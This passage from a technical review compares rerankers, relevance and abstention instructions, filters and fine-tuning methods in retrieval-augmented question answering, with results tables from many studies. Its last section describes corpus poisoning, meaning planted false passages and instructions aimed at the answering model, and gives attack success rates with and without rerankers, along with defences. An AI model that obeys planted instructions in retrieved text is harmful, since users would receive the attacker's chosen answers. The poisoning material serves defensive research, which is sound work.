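An instruction to ignore irrelevant text raises a1 and a0 by similar amounts here, so the reranker's gain stays the same. An abstention instruction makes the reranker more valuable, because the model can no longer answer from memory when the retriever misses the passage. The abstention instruction lowers accuracy in both columns, but without the reranker it also prevents wrong guesses where no relevant passage is present, which would otherwise affect as many as 28% of all questions.

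No published experiment appears to have run the same questions with and without a reranker and with and without a relevance instruction. Cuconasu and colleagues switched the reranker on and off but kept one prompt, while Pandey and Lee and colleagues changed the prompt but not the ranking. *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* comes closest, because it changes the ranking by reversing windows under an abstention instruction. However, it has no matching run without the instruction, and reversing a list is a much more drastic change than leaving out a reranker.

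There also seems to be no comparison of prompts with and without a relevance instruction on a model released in 2026. Lee and colleagues tested their prompt on three open models with up to 30 billion parameters, and Mazuryk and colleagues used even older models. Luo and colleagues gave more recent models an abstention instruction, but they included it in every run. It is therefore unclear whether a relevance instruction still changes the behaviour of the strongest current models.

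A combined test would need more questions than many of these studies used. Suppose turning on the reranker or the instruction changes whether the answer is right for a tenth of the questions. With 1,000 questions, chance could make the reranker's gain look about 2.8 points larger or smaller with the instruction than without it, which is nearly as much as the three-point difference in the invented example. With 4,000 questions, the margin would be about 1.4 points.

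## Filters and training compared with reranking and prompting

A reranker with a fixed cut-off always passes on the same number of passages, even if all of them are irrelevant, and a relevance instruction leaves them in the prompt. A filter can pass on any number, including none. If it passes on none, the model has to answer from memory or decline, even if it would have ignored an instruction to do so.

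The risk is that the filter also removes good passages. Let b1 be the model's accuracy without any passages on the questions for which the retriever found a relevant one, and b0 its accuracy without passages on the other questions. If the filter wrongly empties the prompt for a share m of the questions with a relevant passage, and rightly empties it for a share r of those without one, accuracy changes by

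change = (1 − h) × r × (b0 − a0) − h × m × (a1 − b1)

If the invented system from earlier (h = 0.6, a1 = 80%, a0 = 30%) has b1 = 45% and b0 = 35%, a filter that rejects nine in ten useless sets of passages gains 0.4 × 0.9 × 5 = 1.8 points. If it also rejects one in ten good sets, it loses 0.6 × 0.1 × 35 = 2.1 points, for a net loss of 0.3. A relevant passage usually helps more than an irrelevant one hurts, so a filter has to make far fewer mistakes on good passages than on bad ones.

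### What a filter could gain if it knew the answers

Oh and Thorne (2023), in *Detrimental Contexts in Open-Domain Question Answering*, estimated the most that filtering could achieve. They used Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), a now obsolete answering model that encodes each passage separately and combines them only when it writes the answer. Passage order doesn't affect FiD, so a reranker cannot help once all the passages are in the input.

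FiD answered each question using the top-ranked passage, then the top two, and so on up to 100. With all 100 passages from Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever, it answered 52.5% of Natural Questions correctly, but it answered 62.3% correctly with at least one of the passage counts. On TriviaQA the figures were 72.3% and 77.7%. Removing the passages that had turned a right answer wrong or left a wrong answer wrong raised accuracy on Natural Questions to 61.8%.

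The ten-point gap overstates the harm, because each question had up to 100 chances to be answered correctly and some of the correct answers were luck. Oh and Thorne also read 100 cases in which a passage had apparently made the answer wrong. In 51 of them the new answer was acceptable, for example because it used another spelling or named a second actor who had played the same role. When language models judged the answers by meaning, a gap of about nine points remained, but judging by meaning does not correct for lucky answers.

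Oh and Thorne could not identify the harmful passages without the reference answers. They trained three classifiers to separate passages that had corrected an answer from passages that had made one wrong. The classifiers were right 74% to 76% of the time, less than the 77% they would have scored by labelling every passage helpful. Keeping only the passages to which FiD gave the most attention lowered its accuracy. The researchers suggest that the classifiers had little to distinguish the passages by, because all of them were already highly relevant to the question.

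### Checking the answer against the passage

The filter in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023) runs after Llama-2-13B has answered the question twice, once with the retrieved passage and once without it. A small entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another, checks whether the passage supports the answer given with it. If the support is too weak, the system returns the answer given without the passage. For questions with several steps, the passages must also support every intermediate answer.

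The table gives the scores with the top Google result from Wikipedia, and with a random passage that belonged to a different question.

| Question set | No passage | Google result | Google result, filtered | Random passage | Random passage, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.6 | 41.0 | 38.4 | 28.2 | 29.6 |
| 2WikiMQA (several steps) | 32.0 | 56.0 | 39.9 | 27.0 | 32.0 |
| Bamboogle (several steps) | 47.4 | 68.0 | 55.9 | 39.5 | 47.4 |
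| StrategyQA (unstated steps) | 65.6 | 62.1 | 65.6 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| Fermi (rough estimates) | 27.7 | 27.4 | 28.2 | 22.1 | 27.7 |

With random passages, the filter brought the score back to its level without passages on all five sets. With good search results, it removed two thirds of the benefit of retrieval on 2WikiMQA and more than half on Bamboogle. Yoran and colleagues read cases in which the filter had rejected a passage that led to a correct answer, and found that the entailment model was wrong in about half of them. In at least a third of the rest, the passage did not fully support the answer, probably because the answering model had combined it with knowledge from training. A strict test of support would reject such passages even if it made no errors.

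The study did not include a reranker, and the filter roughly doubles the work of answering. One unusual result was that examples of how to use passages made the model rely more on irrelevant text. The researchers showed the model a few worked examples before each question. With random passages on Natural Questions, the model scored 28.2% when the examples contained no passages, 22.0% when they contained a mixture of good and poor ones, and 17.2% when they contained only good ones.

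### Training on good and bad passages

Yoran and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on 1,000 questions from Natural Questions. They paired each question with the top search result, a low-ranked result or a random passage, chosen with equal probability. The training took a few hours on one GPU.

| Model, on Natural Questions | Google result | Random passage |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 41.0 | 28.2 |
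| Trained without passages | 42.8 | 31.1 |
| Trained on top results only | 46.3 | 31.4 |
| Trained on the mixture | 45.7 | 33.8 |

After mixed training, random text did almost no harm compared with a model trained and tested without passages, which scored 34.1. Unlike the filter, mixed training also kept the benefit of good passages. The trained model beat Llama-2-70B, which reached at most 42.4 with the same search results but without this training.

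The gains did not carry over reliably to other questions. A version trained on 2WikiMQA and StrategyQA scored 64.7 on Bamboogle with Google results, while the untrained model scored 68.0. Bamboogle has only about 120 questions, however. Later work on harder passages gave mixed results. Training on example answers lowered the retrieval scores in NoisyBench, and Amiraz and colleagues found that training Llama-3.1-8B on the most distracting passages did not improve its performance on ordinary reranked passages.

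### Choosing the number of passages

Oh and Thorne's 62.3% is also the highest score FiD could have reached with the ideal cut-off for each question. *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, from December 2025, tries to choose the cut-off without knowing the answer. A small classifier uses only the question to predict whether it needs two, three or four reasoning steps, and is right 87.3% of the time. The system then passes on that number of passages instead of a fixed five.

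The table shows the percentage of exact-match answers when a large BGE cross-encoder ranks the candidates.

| Passages in the prompt | MuSiQue | MultiHop-RAG | 2WikiMQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always five | 17.7 | 60.1 | 48.8 |
| Predicted number, from the top of the list | 16.2 | 61.9 | 48.6 |
| Predicted number, picked from the five by a language model | 19.9 | 62.5 | 52.9 |

Using the classifier alone lowered accuracy on MuSiQue mainly because the shorter list cut off relevant passages ranked fourth or fifth, not because the classifier made mistakes. With a dense retriever, using the correct number of passages for every question gave 12.8% accuracy, compared with 14.1% for always using five. When the researchers made sure that the relevant passages always came first, the correct number gave 56.4% and five gave 48.1%. Choosing the number of passages therefore helps only when the ranking is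 good.

The version that gained on all three sets adds a second reranker, the 12-billion-parameter model Mistral Nemo, which picks the most relevant of the five passages. When Mistral Nemo also had to decide how many passages to keep, it scored 17.1% on MuSiQue, slightly below the score with a fixed five, so the predicted number did help. The cross-encoder is a fairly strong baseline, which makes the gains of two to four points credible. But the answering model, Flan-T5-XL, dates from 2022, and the classifier was trained on datasets whose questions were built with a known number of steps, unlike users' questions.

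### Passages judged by their effect on the answer

A passage can be relevant without helping a particular model, which may already know the answer or may fail to understand the text. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, define the utility of a passage d for a model L and a question q as

u = Acc(L(q, d)) − Acc(L(q, ∅))

A passage's utility is the model's accuracy with the passage minus its accuracy without any. If a model already knows which film features "On the Road Again", the extract from the article about the song has a utility of 0, and the passage about *Smokey and the Bandit II* has a utility of −1 if it misleads the model. A topical relevance measure would give the two passages similar scores.

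Zhang and colleagues labelled useful passages separately for four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Each model answered best with the passages labelled for it, and often second best with those marked by human annotators. The advantage of a model's own passages is partly due to the labelling method, because a passage was labelled useful when the model answered that same question correctly with it. The advantage may therefore be smaller on new questions.

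Selection methods that aren't given the right answer mostly missed these differences. Every model tested did best with passages that a stronger model had selected, even though its own selection should have suited it better. Such methods seem to detect which passages are useful to models in general.

*Optimizing RAG Rerankers with LLM Feedback via Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) starts from an existing reranker and trains it further. During training, the reranker picks passages one at a time, and the answering model answers after each pick. The reward is the quality of that answer compared with what the original reranker's picks would have achieved. No one has to label passages as relevant, but the training needs questions with known answers. The system still uses the reranker after training. Wu and colleagues report that the trained reranker also helped answering models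 it had not trained with, including GPT-4o.

Tests of the method used 100 candidates from BM25. The table gives exact-match scores with the top three passages for HotpotQA and the top five for AmbigNQ, a version of Natural Questions with less ambiguous wording.

| Reranker | HotpotQA, before → after training | AmbigNQ, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (BM25 order) | 24.2 | 20.3 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 17.0 → 18.4 | 31.2 → 32.5 |
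| BGE base | 28.1 → 28.1 | 31.4 → 32.4 |
| Jina v2 | 28.1 → 29.3 | 32.3 → 32.9 |

The feedback added 0.1 to 1.4 points over these baselines, which are proper rerankers. Adding an untrained reranker to BM25 had already raised the AmbigNQ score by 11 to 12 points. On HotpotQA, the Qwen3 reranker did worse than BM25 alone, and the training recovered only a fifth of that loss.

### Training the answering model on hard selections

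A much larger gain comes from BAR-RAG, the method in *Rethinking the Reranker* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The name is misleading, because the finished system contains no new reranker. During training, a selector, itself a language model, picks five of 25 retrieved passages, and the answering model answers the question ten times from them. If p is the share of right answers, the selector's main reward is

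reward = min(p / 0.5, (1 − p) / 0.5)

The reward is 1 when the model is right five times out of ten, 0.4 when it is right eight times and 0 when it is always right. The selector learns to find passages that make the question difficult but still answerable, whereas a reranker should find ones that make it easy. The answering model then trains on the passages the selector chose, and the two steps repeat. After training, the developer discards the selector, and the answering model uses the retriever's top five passages. The lay summary of *Rethinking the Reranker* for the ICML 2026 conference describes the method as training on documents that are challenging but solvable.

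The table shows exact-match scores averaged over seven question sets.

| Answering model | Plain retrieval | With a reranker | Fine-tuned on example answers | BAR-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.0 | 28.0 | 30.4 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.9 | 28.0 | 31.8 | 39.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 31.0 | 34.5 | 40.7 |

Sun and colleagues report an average gain of 10.3% over "strong RAG and reranking baselines". That figure matches their method's average lead over plain retrieval in percentage points, but the lead is 9.0 points over the reranker and 5.8 over ordinary fine-tuning. The reranker was not a strong baseline either. It was an embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, rather than a cross-encoder, and it added only one to two points to a dense retriever's results.

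Most of BAR-RAG's gain comes from rewarding the answering model for right answers on realistic passages, rather than from the selector. On three of the sets, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 31.6 with plain retrieval and 44.2 with the full method. It still averaged 42.2 when trained without the selector, using the same rewards on ordinary search results. On HotpotQA, this simpler version scored 41.9, compared with 38.8 for the full method.

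One published example also raises doubts about what models learn from the hard selections. The question asks which retired Argentine forward was a main player for Valencia CF, and the reference answer is Claudio López. As training proceeds, the selector places "misleading" passages about Mario Kempes alongside those about López. But one of those passages describes Kempes as a retired Argentine forward and one of the club's most iconic players, so he fits the question too. A model trained on this example loses reward for answering "Kempes", even though its passages support that answer.

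After training, a filter added little. Sun and colleagues had the model cite the passages it used, then removed all the others and asked the same questions again. Accuracy changed by half a point or less on the three sets they tested. Removing the cited passages instead cut accuracy by 24 to 27 points. But the test can't detect a distracting passage that the model cited.

The method requires access to the answering model's weights, and a developer who changes models has to train again. The training set had 87,925 questions with known answers. For each question, the selector proposed eight sets of passages and the answering model answered ten times from each, so one pass required 80 answers per question before the answering model's own training began.

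### Refusing when the passages conflict

*Sieve and Sage*, published in September 2026 by Won, An and Lee, uses a filter to decide whether the system should answer at all. A classifier with 149 million parameters (the Sieve) reads the question and five retrieved documents. If it detects misleading text, the system declines to answer without running the language model. Otherwise, the system runs Llama-3-8B (the Sage), which is fine-tuned to answer or to reply that the question is unanswerable.

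The misleading documents are artificial. Some replace the right answer with a false one, some deny the right answer, and some make a similar statement about a different subject. The Sieve trained on only 814 sets of documents, with misleading examples only of the false-answer type, but it also detected many documents of the other two types.

Won and colleagues report accuracy up to 69.4 points higher than that of the untrained model. That gain depends on an unusual scoring rule, under which the system must decline whenever a misleading document is present, even if another document contains the answer. On the set with the 69.4-point gain, 126 of the 226 questions had both kinds of document, so correct answers to them would have been marked wrong. The fine-tuned Llama without the Sieve is a fairer baseline. The full system beat it on four of eight question sets, tied on one and lost on three,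 by up to 17 points on questions with Wikipedia documents.

The comparison has no reranking baseline, but the researchers used a large BGE cross-encoder to rank the artificial documents among the retrieved ones. On medical questions, passages with the right answer had an average rank of 3.7, compared with 2.2 for documents with a false answer and 1.8 for denials. A reranker would therefore have kept most of the misleading documents in the top five.

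Declining so often means the system gives fewer correct answers when the documents are good. On astronomy questions, it correctly answered 13 of the 99 that had an answer and no misleading document. The untrained model correctly answered 22 of them, though it also gave far more answers that counted as wrong. Some of the refusals also seem unnecessary, since in a separate test on 327 questions, the untrained model's accuracy rose from 32.4% to 54.7% when one document denied the right answer, perhaps because the denial repeats the answer's name.

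Won and colleagues also tried removing the misleading document instead of declining to answer. The system leaves out each of the five documents in turn, runs the Sieve on the remaining four, and passes a set that the Sieve doesn't flag to the language model. On 113 questions that the Sieve had flagged, accuracy rose from 24.7% to 86.7%. This method suits a test with one planted document, but removing one document would not be enough if two were misleading.

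The trained system's accuracy on the same question set also fell from 79.6% to about 66% when it received three or seven documents instead of the five used in training. A developer who adds this kind of filter would have to retrain it after changing the reranker's cut-off.

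## Search agents, deployed systems and deliberately misleading documents

In the experiments described so far, the system usually searches once before the model answers. A search agent decides when to stop and may run dozens of searches for one question. The reranker reorders the results of every search, and a misleading passage can affect later queries as well as the answer. Lee and colleagues found that agents tend to trust noisy tool output, so good ranking may matter even more for agents.

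### Reranking at every search

In *Rerank Before You Reason*, Sharifymoghaddam and Lin (2026) tested search agents on BrowseComp-Plus, which has 830 questions that usually take many searches to answer and a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents. The agents were OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, set to low, medium or high reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it acts. For each query, the agent received the first 512 tokens of five documents. Without a reranker, these were an embedding model's top five. With a reranker, a second copy of the agent's model, set to low effort, reordered the top 10, 20 or 50 candidates by listwise ranking and passed on the five it ranked highest. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

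| Agent and reasoning effort | No reranker | 10 candidates | 20 candidates | 50 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20b, low | 17.3 | 19.6 | 23.0 | 25.7 |
| 20b, medium | 35.6 | 39.0 | 43.4 | 49.1 |
| 20b, high | 41.4 | 48.3 | 52.7 | 56.0 |
| 120b, low | 28.2 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 42.7 |
| 120b, medium | 40.4 | 48.7 | 54.0 | 58.0 |
| 120b, high | 51.2 | 54.7 | 59.0 | 63.4 |

Reranking helped in all 18 comparisons, and reranking more candidates always helped more. With 50 candidates, the gains were 8 to 18 points, far above the two or three points that Cuconasu and colleagues found when reranking results from a good dense retriever. The first-stage retriever was much weaker here. With the whole question as the query, the embedding model's top five results included only 14.9% of the documents needed as evidence, and the best reranker raised this to 32.2%. The agents searched at most 12% less often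 with reranking, so most of the gain came from better results per search.

The published confidence intervals, at most 0.4 points either way, are misleadingly narrow because they reflect only repeated grading of the same answers. The table gives 54.0% for the 120b agent at medium effort with 20 candidates, but five complete runs averaged 52.3%, with an interval of about 1.5 points either way. Differences of a point or two between cells may therefore be due to chance, but the large gains are not.

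### When reranking is cheaper than more reasoning

Sharifymoghaddam and Lin compare costs with a weighted count of tokens:

effective token cost = new input + α × cached input + β × output

Cached input is text that the model processed in an earlier step, such as the agent's previous searches. Providers charge less for it, so α is between 0.1 and 0.5. Generated text costs more, so β is between 3 and 7. The next table applies the middle values, 0.3 and 5, to the published token counts for all 830 questions. A token costs more on the larger model, so the figures are comparable only within each model.

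| Set-up | Correct answers | Weighted tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 20b, medium effort, no reranker | 35.6% | 126 |
| 20b, medium effort, 20 candidates reranked | 43.4% | 270 |
| 20b, high effort, no reranker | 41.4% | 539 |
| 120b, medium effort, no reranker | 40.4% | 86 |
| 120b, medium effort, 20 candidates reranked | 54.0% | 200 |
| 120b, medium effort, 50 candidates reranked | 58.0% | 573 |
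| 120b, high effort, no reranker | 51.2% | 1,068 |

Reranking 20 candidates for an agent at medium effort gave two to three more points of accuracy than high effort, at half the cost with the smaller model and a fifth of the cost with the larger one. The saving with the larger model is exaggerated because, at high effort, the 120b agent's history reached the limit of 128,000 tokens and the software began to cut it, after which almost none of the input came from the cache. If the 120b agent had cached 95% of its input, as the 20b agent did, high effort would have cost about 390 million. Reranking 20 candidates would still have been cheaper, but reranking 50 would not.

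At low reasoning effort, raising the effort is a better first step than adding a reranker. The 20b agent searched only about twice per question at low effort, and with 50 candidates reranked it scored 25.7% using about 115 million weighted tokens. At medium effort without a reranker, it scored 35.6% using 126 million.

The listwise reranker processes 20 documents at a time and moves forward in steps of ten, so 20 candidates need one call and 50 need four. Because these windows overlap, it processes 80 documents to rank 50 candidates. A small cross-encoder, Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B, avoids the overlap and uses less compute per token. With the 20b agent at medium effort and 20 candidates, it reached 43.1%, almost the same as listwise ranking, using about 160 million weighted tokens instead of 270 million. With 50 candidates, it reached 44.7%, compared with 49.1% for listwise ranking.

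Reranking has an even clearer advantage in speed. The 120b agent took 16.3 seconds per question at medium effort with 20 candidates reranked, compared with 184.7 seconds at high effort without a reranker. These times are averages over many questions run in parallel, so a single user would wait longer.

### Other retrievers and rerankers on the same questions

Meng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research*, used the same 830 questions but split the documents into 2.8 million passages. They tested five retrievers and combined three of them with three rerankers that score one passage at a time. Reranking raised accuracy in all 35 combinations they tried with two agents, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash.

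The choice of retriever mattered about as much as reranking. With gpt-oss-20b, an embedding model gave 41.7% correct answers alone and 56.8% with the best reranker. BM25 gave 57.2% alone and 68.9% with a three-billion-parameter reranker, close to the 70.1% of an earlier agent that used the much larger GPT-5 with an embedding retriever. BM25 did well because agents write queries like web searches, with keywords and quoted phrases, such as `"90+7" attendance 61700`. On whole documents with its usual settings, however, BM25 was the worst retriever, at 25.9%.

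Search agents' queries are unlike the natural questions on which most rerankers are trained. In one case, an agent looking for a paper listed separate clues in its query, including "section 4.1", "radiation" and "protein". Rank1, a reranker that reasons before it scores, treated "radiation protein" as one concept and gave an irrelevant passage on proteins altered by radiation a score of 0.999 out of 1. Accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3% when the agent's model, gpt-oss-20b, used the agent's latest reasoning to rewrite the queries as full questions for Rank1 in a separate step.

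Both studies probably overstate how much reranking would help an ordinary product. Annotators had checked that the collection contained the evidence for every question, so the agents never needed to decline to answer. Neither study varied a relevance instruction, so the results concern only reranking.

### Shared evaluations

In a shared evaluation, many teams run their own systems on the same questions, and the organisers score the results. The best known for RAG is a track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The 2025 track used 105 requests of two or three sentences each, and assessors judged 22 of them by hand (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*). It scored ranked lists by nDCG and answers mainly by the share of essential facts they fully state,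 so a team could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

One team's results show that answer quality can depend only loosely on ranking quality. Its fused first-stage list scored 0.646 on nDCG@30, and its lists from three rerankers scored 0.536, 0.624 and 0.657. Judging by the run names, the same system then wrote answers from each of the four lists. Those answers stated between 27% and 29% of the essential facts, and the answers from the worst list did as well as any. GPT-5, writing from what appears to be the best list, stated 47%, compared with 28% for the team's usual system.

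In *MIT Lincoln Laboratory at TREC 2025 Retrieval-Augmented Generation Track*, Gwon, Smith and Jedidi designed their entries to isolate the effect of each stage. They searched with SPLADE, a trained form of keyword search, and added either a Qwen reranker or a step that splits the request into about eight smaller questions, or both. GPT-5 wrote all the answers. The track scored the answers twice, once against a list of essential facts edited by assessors and once against a list compiled by language models.

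| Search pipeline | nDCG@30 | Essential facts, edited list | Essential facts, automatic list |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPLADE | 0.596 | 44% | 51% |
| SPLADE, reranked | 0.611 | 50% | 52% |
| Request split, SPLADE | 0.605 | 48% | 52% |
| Request split, SPLADE, reranked | 0.625 | 47% | 53% |

With the edited list, the reranker added six points when the request stayed whole and took away one point when the team split it. With the automatic list, it added one point in both cases. Each figure is based on only 22 requests, so none of these differences is reliable. Gwon and colleagues conclude that a strong answering model can make up for small weaknesses in retrieval. Another reason for the small differences is that in every pipeline, including those without a reranker, a language model chose a set of passages before GPT-5 received them, which is much of what a reranker does.

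The 2026 track asked for cited reports of up to 1,024 words. In *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026*, Zendel, Ran and colleagues (2026) found in their own tests that the model writing the report affected the score more than the pipeline around it. Replacing GPT-5.6-Sol with weaker models lowered the score by 0.40 to 1.07 on a three-point scale, while ten of twelve pipeline changes moved it by at most 0.07. In most of their runs, the agent marked which retrieved passages to keep, and the rest were dropped from the prompt. Agents discarded nearly three quarters of the passages in the early runs.

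Answer scores also depend on which model does the scoring. When Zendel and colleagues changed only the language model that compared their system's answers with the organisers' baseline, the system's win rate on the same 20 topics rose from 17.5% to 45.0%, a larger change than most gains from reranking.

### Reports from built systems

Developers' accounts of their own systems show which failures occur in practice. *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (2024) draws on case studies of several systems. Three of its failures concern retrieval:

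- The collection doesn't contain the answer, and the system replies anyway.
- The document with the answer ranks too low to reach the user.
- The search finds the document, but a later step that merges or trims the results drops it.

A reranker addresses the second failure, and an abstention instruction addresses the first. Neither addresses the third, unless the reranker is the step that drops the document. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* similarly separates errors into cases where the search missed the evidence, the evidence didn't fit into the final prompt, or the model had the evidence and still answered wrongly. A developer who sorts a few hundred logged errors this way can estimate how much a reranker could help before buying one.

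Case reports rarely show how often each failure happens. They cover only the failures that someone noticed, and a refusal is easier to notice than a fluent wrong answer taken from a distracting passage. They also usually lack a control condition. A team that adds a reranker often changes its passage length, prompt or model in the same period, so a drop in complaints doesn't show which change helped. Subedi and colleagues' test on the Wyoming transport chatbot is a rare exception.

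Companies' own figures usually include a comparison, but often only of retrieval. The best-known example is Anthropic's 2024 report on contextual retrieval, a method in which a language model adds a short explanation to each passage before indexing, so that a passage beginning "This match" also names the match. With ordinary embeddings, 5.7% of relevant passages were missing from the top 20 results. Adding the explanations and keyword search reduced this to 2.9%, and adding a reranker as well reduced it to 1.9%. The headline 67% reduction combines all of these changes, and the reranker accounts for one percentage point. At the invented rate of half a point of accuracy per point of hit rate, the reranker would add half a point of accuracy.

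Such figures come from collections that the company chose, and customers' data is usually private, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. The company also has an interest in the result. Anthropic sells the kind of model that writes the explanations, and makers of rerankers publish many of the other figures. The figures may still be correct, but a company has little reason to publish a test in which its product made no difference.

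### Documents written to mislead

Distracting passages are usually accidental, but some people deliberately write false passages and place them where a system will index them, such as on a public web page. Researchers call this corpus poisoning. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured how often it makes a system give the attacker's chosen wrong answer. They used 500 questions from Natural Questions, with Llama-3-8B as the answering model, and compared a system without a reranker to systems with one of two small cross-encoders as the reranker.

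| Planted text | No reranker | MiniLM reranker | ELECTRA reranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain false statements | 37.0% | 27.6% | 30.2% |
| Instructions aimed at the model | 67.2% | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| Four other published attacks | 44.2–85.8% | 3.0–34.8% | 7.0–31.6% |

Although the rerankers were trained only on honest text, they stopped nearly all the planted instructions and much of the other misleading text. Yang and colleagues explain that a cross-encoder processes each passage closely enough to give incoherent text a lower score. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) also reports that splitting documents into passages and reranking them removes much of the effect of existing attacks.

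The protection is weaker than it looks. Yang and colleagues had fine-tuned the rerankers on text from the same field and added a step that evens out differences between candidates before scoring, so an off-the-shelf reranker may protect less well. The attacks were also not designed with rerankers in mind. Both papers then develop attacks that account for the reranker and report that these succeed much more often.

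Plain false statements succeeded only a fifth to a quarter less often, because they are coherent. Like the altered passages in Chen and colleagues' tests, a false statement can match the question as closely as a true one. A confident falsehood also satisfies the instruction that Sharifymoghaddam and Lin gave their cross-encoder, which was to find passages that "answer the query".

A relevance instruction has the same weakness. A planted passage is on topic and states an answer, so a model told to rely on relevant passages will rely on it, and an instruction to abstain when no passage answers the question won't apply.

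Some defences use signals other than relevance. Yin, Qi and Cheng (2026), in *ProGRank*, rescore the retrieved passages to demote planted ones, without further training, and report more robust results with little harm to ordinary answers. In *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), the language model answers the question from each document separately, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system then keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't conflict, preferring higher-ranked documents to break ties. With ten documents, this takes ten extra answers and 45 comparisons.

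Shen and colleagues prove that if an attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents and the contradiction checker makes few enough errors, the chance that their method keeps a planted document approaches zero as the number of documents grows. With a perfect checker, the method keeps exactly the honest documents whenever they are in the majority.

The method treats a high rank as a sign of reliability, which is reasonable for a web search engine that has been tuned for decades to favour trustworthy sites. Reordering the results by relevance with a cross-encoder would erase that information, so a developer who wants to use both relevance and reliability would need to keep the search engine's original ranks. Checking for agreement between pages can also fail when a fact has changed recently, because most of the retrieved pages may still give the old answer, and the check would then discard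 the one page that is up to date.
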